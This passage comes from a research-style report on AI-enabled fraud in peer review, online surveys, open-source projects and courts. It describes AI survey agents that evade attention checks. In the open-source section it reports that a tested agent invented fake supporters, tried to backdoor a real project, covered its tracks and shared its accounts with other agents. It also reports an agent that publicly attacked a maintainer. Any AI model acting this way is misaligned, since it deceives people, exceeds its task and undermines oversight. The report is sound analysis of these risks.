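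An online editor saves a version history automatically, while faking one used to mean typing out weeks of false starts. An AI agent could probably do that typing now, although it would have to start before the deadline to get the dates right. Authors who had written honestly on their own computers without saving old drafts were in a difficult position because they had no history to show.

### Allies among the reviewers

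Some dishonest reviewers form collusion rings, groups whose members secretly favor one another while posing as independent judges, rather than just saving themselves work. Conferences make this easier by letting reviewers bid, or say which papers they would like to review. Software then assigns papers based on the bids and how well each reviewer's past work matches the topic.

Members of a collusion ring used to be colleagues who trusted each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes strangers who now recruit each other on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. They exchange their paper titles or numbers, bid to review each other's papers, and promise high scores.

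In theory, deals in which two reviewers agree to praise each other's papers should collapse. Praising the partner's paper takes effort and might get the reviewer caught, while the score on the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does. Each does better by reviewing honestly whatever the other does, and since both can expect this, neither should make the deal in the first place.

Xing and Brian argue that deals to trade favorable reviews survive because partners can punish each other later. Authors see the reviews of their papers, the next deadline is months away, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word. Most of the work is writing praise that will convince the other reviewers. Language models reduce that work, which makes the deals easier to sustain, but a ring still needs real reviewers whom the conference has accepted, and any of them could report it.

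A ring's chance of success depends heavily on how the conference assigns papers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated thousands of conferences to show this. Suppose that each paper has *R* reviewers, that its author has *m* allies, and that the conference draws reviewers at random from a pool of *A* people. The average number of allies among the paper's reviewers, which they call its exposure, is approximately

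*E* = *Rm*/*A*

In a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper and a pool of 10,000, *E* is 4 × 19 / 10,000, or about 0.0076, so an ally reviews roughly one in 130 of the ring's papers. The ally's top score changes the decision only if the paper was close to the threshold, as about 31% of the papers an ally reviewed were in the simulation. Multiplying 0.0076 by 31% gives about 0.24%, close to the 0.243% of the ring's papers that got in through collusion.

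Bidding removes this protection. If each ally's bid has a 30% chance of being granted, the chance that all 19 bids fail is 0.7^19, or about 0.1%. Usually at least four succeed, which is enough to fill every reviewer slot.

| How the conference assigns reviewers | Papers with at least one ally as reviewer | Ring's papers accepted through collusion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77% | 0.243% |
| Grants 10% of allies' bids | 86.8% | 42.7% |
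| Grants 30% of allies' bids | 99.9% | 71.0% |

Being larger protects a conference only in the first case. Doubling the pool halves *E* but doesn't affect allies who can choose each other's papers.

A simulation can show that a particular rule has this effect under stated assumptions, which would be almost impossible to test at a real conference, but not how many rings exist or how often real conferences grant rings' bids. Li and colleagues matched their model to ordinary features of real conferences, such as acceptance rates and how often two committees disagree, but they had no data on actual rings. The model accepts the papers with the highest average scores, whereas senior reviewers at real conferences might question four glowing reviews of a poor paper, so 71.0% may be too high.

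The random-assignment figure may also be too low because *A*, the number of people who could review the paper, might be 200 in a narrow specialty instead of 10,000. If all 20 members of the ring work in that specialty, *E* rises to about 0.38, and an ally would review roughly one paper in three.

### Assigning reviewers and limiting submissions

Completely random assignment would give many papers to people who don't understand them. A conference can instead cap the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Xing and Brian cite earlier research that found the cap reduced match quality by 5% to 15%. They add that randomness makes it harder for partners to police each other, because a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid but didn't get the paper.

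The cap must be strict to stop a large ring. Li and colleagues calculate that a conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of the allies' bids to keep the 20-member ring's chance of reaching a paper below 10%. Ignoring the highest and lowest score for each paper is easier, but in their simulation it removed only about a third of a ring's advantage.

The harm would be hard to notice without such precautions. In Xing and Brian's simulation, collusion pushed out 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers. Rejected authors could not know why their papers had been turned down.

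Conferences also have too many papers to review. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. Shan and colleagues warn that papers that take little effort to produce could do harm even if reviewers reject them all. Many conferences accept a fairly constant share of submissions, so a large number of worthless papers would raise the number of places and improve the odds for every other paper, including others by whoever submitted the worthless ones.

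In response, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions for 2027, according to Li and colleagues. Anyone who submits three or more papers must review at least six, and only people with accepted papers at major conferences count as qualified reviewers. The limit makes it harder for someone to flood the conference with papers unless they have many false identities. It is far too high to affect an ordinary author, or a dishonest one who submits a single fabricated paper.

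Requiring authors to review makes them share the work their submissions create, and those who cheat risk having their own papers rejected. But reluctant reviewers have more reason to let a language model do the job. Authors who review are also judging their competitors. Li and colleagues simulated a system in which only qualified authors could review. When some reviewers gave rivals unfairly low scores, authors who had been qualified from the start got about 10% more papers accepted than the rest. Without this sabotage, the two groups did almost equally well. A ring of colluding reviewers has more to gain from sabotage than a lone reviewer, because any of its members could get the place a rejected paper would have taken.

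### Declared AI reviews

At its 2026 conference, AAAI itself provided one clearly labeled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. The system produced all of them in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

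In a survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those who assessed the AI reviews found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but more likely to contain errors and to exaggerate minor problems. Nearly half of the reviewers and senior reviewers who responded said the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

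The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so its results are opinions rather than measurements of accuracy. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers with errors they had inserted. It found substantially more of these errors than a model simply asked for a review.

A labeled AI review deceives nobody, and an organizer who already has one gains little from a reviewer who secretly submits another AI review. It can also provide a second opinion on a paper whose human reviewers all belong to the same collusion ring, as long as senior reviewers read it and the authors have not hidden instructions for the model in the paper. The AAAI system could run code to check some of the mathematics, but it worked from the same PDF as the human reviewers, so it could not establish whether the authors had carried out the experiments they described.

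## Online surveys

Pollsters cannot look up which candidate somebody prefers, so they have to take the respondent's word for it. Many also pay for answers, which gives people with no interest in the questions a reason to take part.

Cheap online surveys mostly use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys for small payments. Anyone can join, and the company offers members surveys that fit what they have said about themselves. If a ten-minute survey pays $1.50, an honest member earns $9 an hour. A liar who invents a person and keeps the details consistent takes at least as long, and so earns no more. Clicking through in two minutes raises the rate to $45 an hour, so researchers long assumed that fakers would be careless.

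Survey designers use several kinds of checks to catch bogus answers. An attention check tells the respondent to choose a particular answer, such as "disagree" in the third row. A consistency check asks for the same fact twice, perhaps as an age and later as a year of birth. Trap questions ask about things that almost nobody has done. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 American adults from an opt-in sample in November 2024. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% claimed payments from a government railroad agency that has not existed since 1920. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one question.

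Fakers may say yes to seem eligible for more surveys. Mercer could not tell for certain who was lying, but 7% of the sample answered yes to at least ten of 15 other yes/no questions, which honest people almost never do. Among those who passed all the trap questions, 1% did.

Careless fakers have little effect on the results when a question splits the public evenly, but they can badly distort estimates of anything rare. If 5% of respondents say yes to everything, a belief held by 50% of people appears to have 52.5% support, and one held by 1% appears to have about 6%. In an opt-in poll for *The Economist*, 20% of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. A mail survey of randomly selected people found 3%, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*.

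### Westwood's synthetic respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built to fake survey responses. The agent reads each survey page, passes the question to a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) and enters the answer. For each survey, it takes on a new persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. Along with each question, the model receives the persona and all its earlier questions and answers. The instructions are about 500 words long and do not cover individual questions.

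The personas gave consistent answers. An 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sporting events, because hers had grown up. Personas with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, compared with 30% for those who had not finished high school.

Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks under each of 300 personas. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or won a presidential election, so trap questions like Mercer's would probably not have caught it. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

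A typical survey cost about five cents to complete, compared with a standard payment of $1.50. Someone faking answers used to need ten minutes to keep them consistent, but can now pay about five cents for consistent answers.

These results are about the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the model, without the slower software that imitates mouse movements and typing. The agent also never had to join a real panel or keep an account there. Westwood does not claim that AI respondents dominate panels, and says their number may be impossible to measure exactly.

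### Changing a result

Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 fake respondents who all backed the trailing candidate would have put that candidate ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error.

So few fake responses are needed because the polls were close. Among 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fakes can reverse it. Seventeen human liars could do the same. AI can produce all 17 sets of answers for less than a dollar, but it does not get them into the poll. If a company with 200,000 members picked 1,600 at random, an attacker would need roughly 2,100 accounts to expect 17 places. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected for the poll, and that polls using randomly chosen addresses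 are probably immune.

Agents could also mislead scientists without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike if the target is a democracy. The agent guessed the direction of the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers supported it strongly:

| Respondents | Support a strike on a non-democracy | Support a strike on a democracy |
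|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier replication | 50% | 41% |
| Westwood's agent | 57% | 23% |

If one respondent in ten were such an agent, the nine-point gap among people would appear to be about 11.5 points. Careless humans usually add noise, which makes a real effect harder to see, but an agent can exaggerate the effect the researcher hopes to find, and the researcher is less likely to suspect that result.

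### People who paste in answers

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that participants in the debate fail to distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot and AI agents that complete whole surveys. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot may still have given their real age and chosen their own answers to the multiple-choice questions.

Researchers can detect pasting by recording keystrokes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 people surveyed on the platform Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed into the survey, despite deterrents. Some may have had help from another person rather than AI. The study estimates that undetected cheating on this scale can shrink measured effects by 10% and force researchers to recruit up to 30% more people.

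In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They judged that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI to answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so they could not calculate how often these judgments were wrong. They also could not tell a polished answer from one that a model had invented. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but also lowered data quality.

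Counting every attempt to copy or paste gives a much higher figure. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot did one or the other. Xu and Malkin treat such figures as upper limits, since people also copy text for other reasons.

### Agents in real panels

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of automated respondents. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that flagged many agents but few humans. The best one flagged typing that was too fast or uniform, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting. Others used instructions in transparent text, like the hidden phrases at ICML. The researchers then gave the survey to respondents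 from seven platforms.

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

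The last column includes some wrongly flagged humans, so it is not the share of agents. People at home may also fail by pasting text or looking up answers. Prolific's 6.0% was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person, but MTurk's 41.0% is far too high to be explained by false alarms. MTurk respondents rated using AI in surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once flagged responses were removed.

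To find out whether better agents could evade the tests, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to try to build them. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh agent, whose designer knew every test and could practice on the survey, escaped detection every time. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

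That expense would deter someone who wants to earn money from surveys, but it would matter much less to someone who wants to change a poll, because 17 such responses would cost only about $106. That attacker's main obstacles are still getting enough accounts and learning which tests to expect.

A study funded by Prolific found even fewer agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, so this result is weak evidence that the detector would catch agents built to evade it. Westwood, who declined to join the study, noted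 that outsiders cannot test the detector.

The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots the researchers tested on the survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, concludes that the detector mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the detector had missed the best agents.

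Surveys with an open link do not require an account. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### The panel companies' reply

In their reply, Rothschild, Gordon and three colleagues argue that passing a single survey is much easier than staying on a panel. Companies such as Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise, and CloudResearch follow each member over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. The group also objects that Westwood withheld the code, but Westwood withheld only the part that submits answers to a survey website and published the part that generates them. Others can therefore check the answers but not the agent's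 performance on a live page.

Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, makes the companies' case in *The AI agent debate in online research*. Prolific checks members' identity documents and promises researchers double the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent, though this covers only the agents somebody detects. Bradley considers inattentive humans a more immediate problem and says low prices are misleading. By Prolific's figures, a good respondent costs $8.26 on panels that manage their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces, after accounting for the poor responses researchers have to discard. Prolific runs the first kind of panel, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

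An identity check stops one person from opening fifty accounts, but it does not show who answers the questions. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that the people using agents are survey participants hoping to earn a few dollars. Their agents can answer fluently about a shampoo they have never used. People can also sell their accounts. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk identification numbers.

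Asking for a name and address can make a sample worse. When Mercer kept only respondents who matched a commercial file of registered voters, the share who said yes to ten or more questions rose from 7% to 12%. This happened because many honest people had refused to give their details, while some fakers gave details that matched, possibly somebody else's.

### Samples that nobody can join

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the respondents themselves. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, picks home addresses at random and writes to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. Where a country keeps a population register, researchers can select named residents instead, which makes it easier to confirm that the right person answered.

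An individual can still profit from lying under this method. Pew pays an average of $11 per survey, so a member who had an automated agent answer for five cents would make money. But each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) estimates that a cheat could make about $22 a month on its panel, compared with $30,000 a month from five automated accounts that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day on opt-in panels. To plant 17 respondents among 1,600, someone would have to control about 1% of the country's homes.

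A British example shows that how respondents are recruited matters more than whether they answer online. In 2025, the Bible Society used opt-in YouGov polls to report that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that YouGov later found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 poll and admitted that it had not applied some of its checks properly, but did not blame AI.

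The British Social Attitudes survey, which picks addresses at random, found no revival in churchgoing. Its respondents have also answered mostly online since 2020. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, the share of adults who attend a Christian service every week fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025.

Random selection is expensive. Paying 1,600 respondents $11 each costs $17,600, compared with $2,400 at $1.50 each. The researcher also has to pay for letters, reminders and telephone interviews with people who do not want to answer online. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to The Conway Daily Sun.

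Recruiting a panel by post is slow, but surveying it afterwards is quick. For a 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) invited its online members on August 24 and 25 and sent the last reminder on August 29. Large organizations can spread the cost of recruitment over many surveys. A doctoral student who needs 300 people for one experiment usually cannot, unless an existing panel sells space in its surveys for a few questions.

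Random samples have other weaknesses. Many people ignore the letter, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. Pew notes that some random-sample polls in recent elections were far off because the pollsters had adjusted them badly. It also notes that opt-in polls can give results similar to those of random samples on simple questions, such as whether adults approve of the president. The extra expense of random sampling is easiest to justify for questions about young people or rare beliefs, where a few false respondents can distort the results most.

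## Open-source software projects

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and suggest changes to. Much of the internet depends on it, and a widely used program may have only one or two unpaid people looking after it. A volunteer project has to find its helpers among the strangers who turn up.

Most projects grant trust in steps. A newcomer offers a small change, and a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, decides whether to accept it. After months of good changes, the maintainer may let the newcomer alter the code directly. The maintainer can test whether a change works but cannot see why someone offered it. An employer might ask for references, but maintainers mostly judge newcomers by their work. They rely on few people being willing to do years of honest work just to betray the project once.

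This signal is less wasteful than education in Spence's model because the work is useful. The project can keep the good changes even if the contributor turns out to be dishonest.

### The patient contributor

The best-known betrayal of this kind involved xz, a file compression tool that many versions of Linux include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" gained control of xz.

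| Step | Date | Time since first change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan offers a first, harmless change | October 2021 | – |
| Other accounts start pressing the maintainer | April 2022 | 6 months |
| Jia Tan can alter the code directly | December 2022 | 14 months |
| Jia Tan hides a backdoor in the code | February 2024 | 28 months |
| An outsider discovers it | March 2024 | 29 months |

Lasse Collin, who had helped design the xz format, maintained the software. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's changes. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in a month later. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, wrote that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part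 of the project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. Securelist describes the identities behind the campaign as little more than free email addresses, a few online accounts and some messages. Cox's timeline lists only seven emails from Kumar and Ens over two months.

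The expensive part of the attack was the useful work Jia Tan did on xz beforehand. If that work took ten hours a week, it would total about 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at $50 an hour. This would deter a vandal, but a government or a criminal group might consider it a bargain for secret access to a large number of computers.

Andres Freund found the backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that logins on his test systems were using too much processing power and looked for the cause, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, test releases of Debian and Fedora, two major versions of Linux, included it. No reviewer had spotted it in the code, and it might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had run faster.

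We know about this attack, like the conspiracies that Grimes studied, because it failed. We cannot tell how many other contributors have tried the same thing, or whether any succeeded.

### Waiting in a hundred projects at once

AI agents could do most of what Jia Tan did before the attack: find small bugs, write fixes and answer comments politely. The attacker would still have to wait a year or more to be trusted, but could work on many projects at once, spreading the risk in a way that a person who devotes two years to a single project cannot. If one operator ran an AI contributor in each of 100 projects, and each had an independent 5% chance of gaining direct control of the code, the operator would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

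In the xz attack, accounts were easy to create, and the obstacle was the years of competent work. AI therefore threatens a different part of the protection in open-source projects than it does in online reviews, where a believable account was already harder to get than the text.

A hundred contributors run by one operator might share habits or equipment, so exposing one could lead investigators to others. Maintainers may also give less weight to useful changes once they know an AI agent can produce them, as employers did with tailored cover letters. Honest newcomers would then have to work longer to earn the same trust.

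### An agent invents its own supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent created fake accounts and used them to pressure a real maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, but it instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project outside the test, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026).

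AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that researched an open-source project's maintainers, invented several people and had them argue for its code change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left instructions for other agents on how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

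The institute had deliberately given the agent open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going outside the test, but the agent also went outside the test in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

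An AI agent's attempt to backdoor an open-source project lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent copied the easy part of the xz attack, inventing supporters, without first earning any trust. The incident is good evidence that a model can invent accomplices without being asked, but little evidence about whether an agent could pass as a loyal contributor for two years.

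The institute then replayed the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing the models did could reach a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

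Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes concluded this because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Some models in Squire's marketplace experiment excused a fraud in a similar way. A safeguard that depends on the model recognizing harm can fail if the model concludes that the harm isn't real.

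Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. In separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive developers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The models were tested with their filters off, so these results do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

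Outside tests, too, agents have put pressure on maintainers. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, after a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent used no fake supporters, but a tired volunteer might give in to this kind of pressure as well.

### Reports of flaws that do not exist

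Projects also ask strangers to report security flaws, and some pay for good reports. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, started paying in April 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026.

False vulnerability reports had become easy to write but still took a long time to dismiss. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl was getting three or four security reports a week. Several of the seven people on its security team usually worked on each one, for anywhere from hours to days, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes an AI-generated report of a crash that never happened, supposedly caused by a function that did not exist.

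In other slides, Stenberg says that many senders honestly believe they have a case and cannot tell AI fabrications from the truth. He estimates that 30% to 70% of submissions had this problem, though he says the exact rate is hard to assess. But the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says that rewards tempted people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

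Stenberg first tried to make people declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In terms of the inequality at the start of this report, the project could not raise the penalty *F* or the cost *c*, so it cut the gain *b*. This discourages both liars and hopeful amateurs, and nobody has to tell them apart.

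The reports kept coming, but they got better. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026 they were typically accurate, though too wordy. He argues that the project cannot ignore real flaws just because AI found them. It is hard to say how much ending the rewards helped, because AI tools also improved over the same months.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small team. Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each took only four hours, handling a week's reports would take all seven members of the security team 40 hours each.

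The project responded by asking people, since October 26, to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). More than 90% of past submissions were less serious than that.

### Keeping the door open to newcomers

The simplest defense against dishonest contributors is to refuse changes from strangers. SQLite, a database program found on most phones, has long accepted very little code from outsiders. The same policy would have kept Jia Tan out of xz. But xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, needed help, which is partly why the pressure to share control of the project worked on him. A closed project also still has to find its next maintainer.

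A milder option is to limit how much each newcomer can submit. The curl project now lets each contributor have only two changes open at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, often with long generated explanations. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand what their own agents produced. The limit gives reviewers time to ask them about it and hardly affects a beginner with one good idea, but someone with fifty false identities could still have a hundred changes open.

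Some projects ask a known member to vouch for a newcomer. Debian requires applicants for full membership to have an existing member's support and a cryptographic key that other members have signed, usually after checking the applicant's identity. Vouching works well against a crowd of new accounts like Kumar and Ens, whom nobody would have known. It would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, because Collin trusted his co-maintainer. In March 2024, after the backdoor was in place, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's compression code, so vouching could have spread his mistake to other projects.

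Once a project admits an impostor, that person can vouch for fifty more. The project can contain the damage by limiting how many people each member may vouch for, and by checking everyone a member vouched for if one of them turns out to be an impostor. Vouching still favors people with connections, as recommendations do in hiring.

Requiring several people to approve each change is fairer to newcomers, because reviewers judge the code rather than the newcomers' connections. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a well-hidden attack, one reviewer misses it 70% of the time, and three independent reviewers all miss it 34% of the time. If the attacker secretly controls two of the three, the chance of missing it returns to 70%. Reviewers also have to look in the right place. Jia Tan hid part of the backdoor in test files that people seldom read, and another part in the published package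 that was missing from the public code. The curl project guards against both tricks by banning files that humans cannot read and by letting anyone rebuild a release to check that it matches the code.

Many small projects do not have three reviewers. AI can provide an extra reader, and the curl project already uses AI tools to review code. But an attacker may be able to test different versions of malicious code on the same tools until the tools miss one.

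Verified identities would make it harder for one operator to pose as a hundred contributors, and would give the police someone to look for. They would not stop a government that can supply genuine documents, or impostors who use stolen identities, as the North Korean job applicants did. They would also exclude honest programmers with good reasons to hide their names, such as those living under repressive governments.

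Projects can avoid much of this exclusion by letting anyone suggest a change and saving the strict checks for the few people who can publish the software. In xz, those people were Collin and Jia Tan. Requiring a second person to approve every release would not have been enough if that person was Collin, who was overworked and trusted Jia Tan. Companies that depend on such a program could pay an outside reviewer to examine each release. They could also pay the maintainer, so that an exhausted volunteer does not have to hand the project to whoever offers to help.

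## Courts

Judges expect some of the people in front of them to lie, unlike journal editors and pollsters, who mostly assume honesty. Much of court procedure exists to make lying risky. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under US federal law. Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones. Each side stands to lose money, so it has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's account, often with a lawyer's help. At trial, that lawyer can question the other side's witnesses.

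Perjury law raises the penalty *F* in the inequality at the start of this report, while the documents and the opponent raise the detection rate *p*. These safeguards don't depend on good writing being hard to produce, so lying successfully with a language model is much harder in a contested trial than on a review website. But most cases never reach a trial, and judges accept many claims that nobody has tested.

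### Questions the witness did not foresee

Suppose a man falsely claims that he lent his cousin $8,000 in cash over lunch. He can prepare the date, the amount and the reason. In cross-examination, the cousin's lawyer asks him which bank the money came from, who sat at the next table and how he got home. An honest lender would remember some of these details and forget others, but a liar has to invent them or claim to have forgotten. Each invention gives the lawyer something to check. If he names a bank, for example, the lawyer can look at his bank statements.

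Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested unexpected questions in a 2009 experiment, *Outsmarting the Liars*. Some pairs of people had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, and others only pretended they had. Interviewers questioned each person separately. The liars' stories matched well on predictable questions but not on unexpected ones, such as a request to draw the restaurant's layout. By comparing each pair's answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers correctly classified up to 80% of participants as liars or truth-tellers.

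One contradiction between two witnesses is weak evidence of lying, because honest people also remember things differently. If two honest witnesses agree on nine details in ten, they will disagree about at least one of six details 47% of the time. Two lying witnesses who agree on only half will disagree about at least one of the six 98% of the time, and usually about several.

Judges and jurors are poor at telling from a witness's manner whether the witness is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review of about 200 studies, found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People whose work involves spotting lies did no better. Most of these experiments used short statements and low stakes, so they may understate how well a jury can detect lies after days of evidence. The results still suggest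 that cross-examination works mainly by producing contradictions and checkable facts rather than by making liars look nervous.

Hostile questioning can also damage honest testimony. In 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne asked five- and six-year-olds questions modeled on cross-examination. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

A language model can help a dishonest witness prepare by playing the opposing lawyer for hours, so that fewer questions come as a surprise. If the witness testifies by video link, the model could also suggest answers during the hearing, which the court can prevent by requiring the witness to attend in person. AI can also help the opponent by searching thousands of pages of documents for contradictions, even when the case is too small to justify the cost of a team of lawyers.

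### Claims that nobody tests

If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can usually win by default, with the court examining little or none of the evidence. Many American debt collection cases end this way. In 2010, it emerged that Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC, had been signing as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, largely without checking them. Courts had accepted his sworn statements until lawyers for a few homeowners questioned him under oath.

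Suppose somebody sues strangers for $2,000 each over invented invoices and pays $75 per filing. If 60% ignore the claim and the court rejects all the others, each lie brings in $1,125 on average before any penalty. If one false claim in 200 led to a conviction, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $225,000 to deter the liar, and prison might well be that bad. The liar would also have to collect the money from the defendants' wages or bank accounts, and many defendants would object at that point. A real contractor who adds two invented repairs to a genuine bill runs much less risk.

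Small claims hearings are often short, and the parties usually have no lawyers. A judge may first see screenshots at the hearing. Judges also grant emergency protection orders after hearing only one side, because waiting could put someone in danger. ABA Journal quotes a speaker at a 2026 legal technology conference who expected a judge to assume that a recording of threats in a domestic assault case was probably valid. Another speaker worried about fake recordings of racist remarks in employment disputes.

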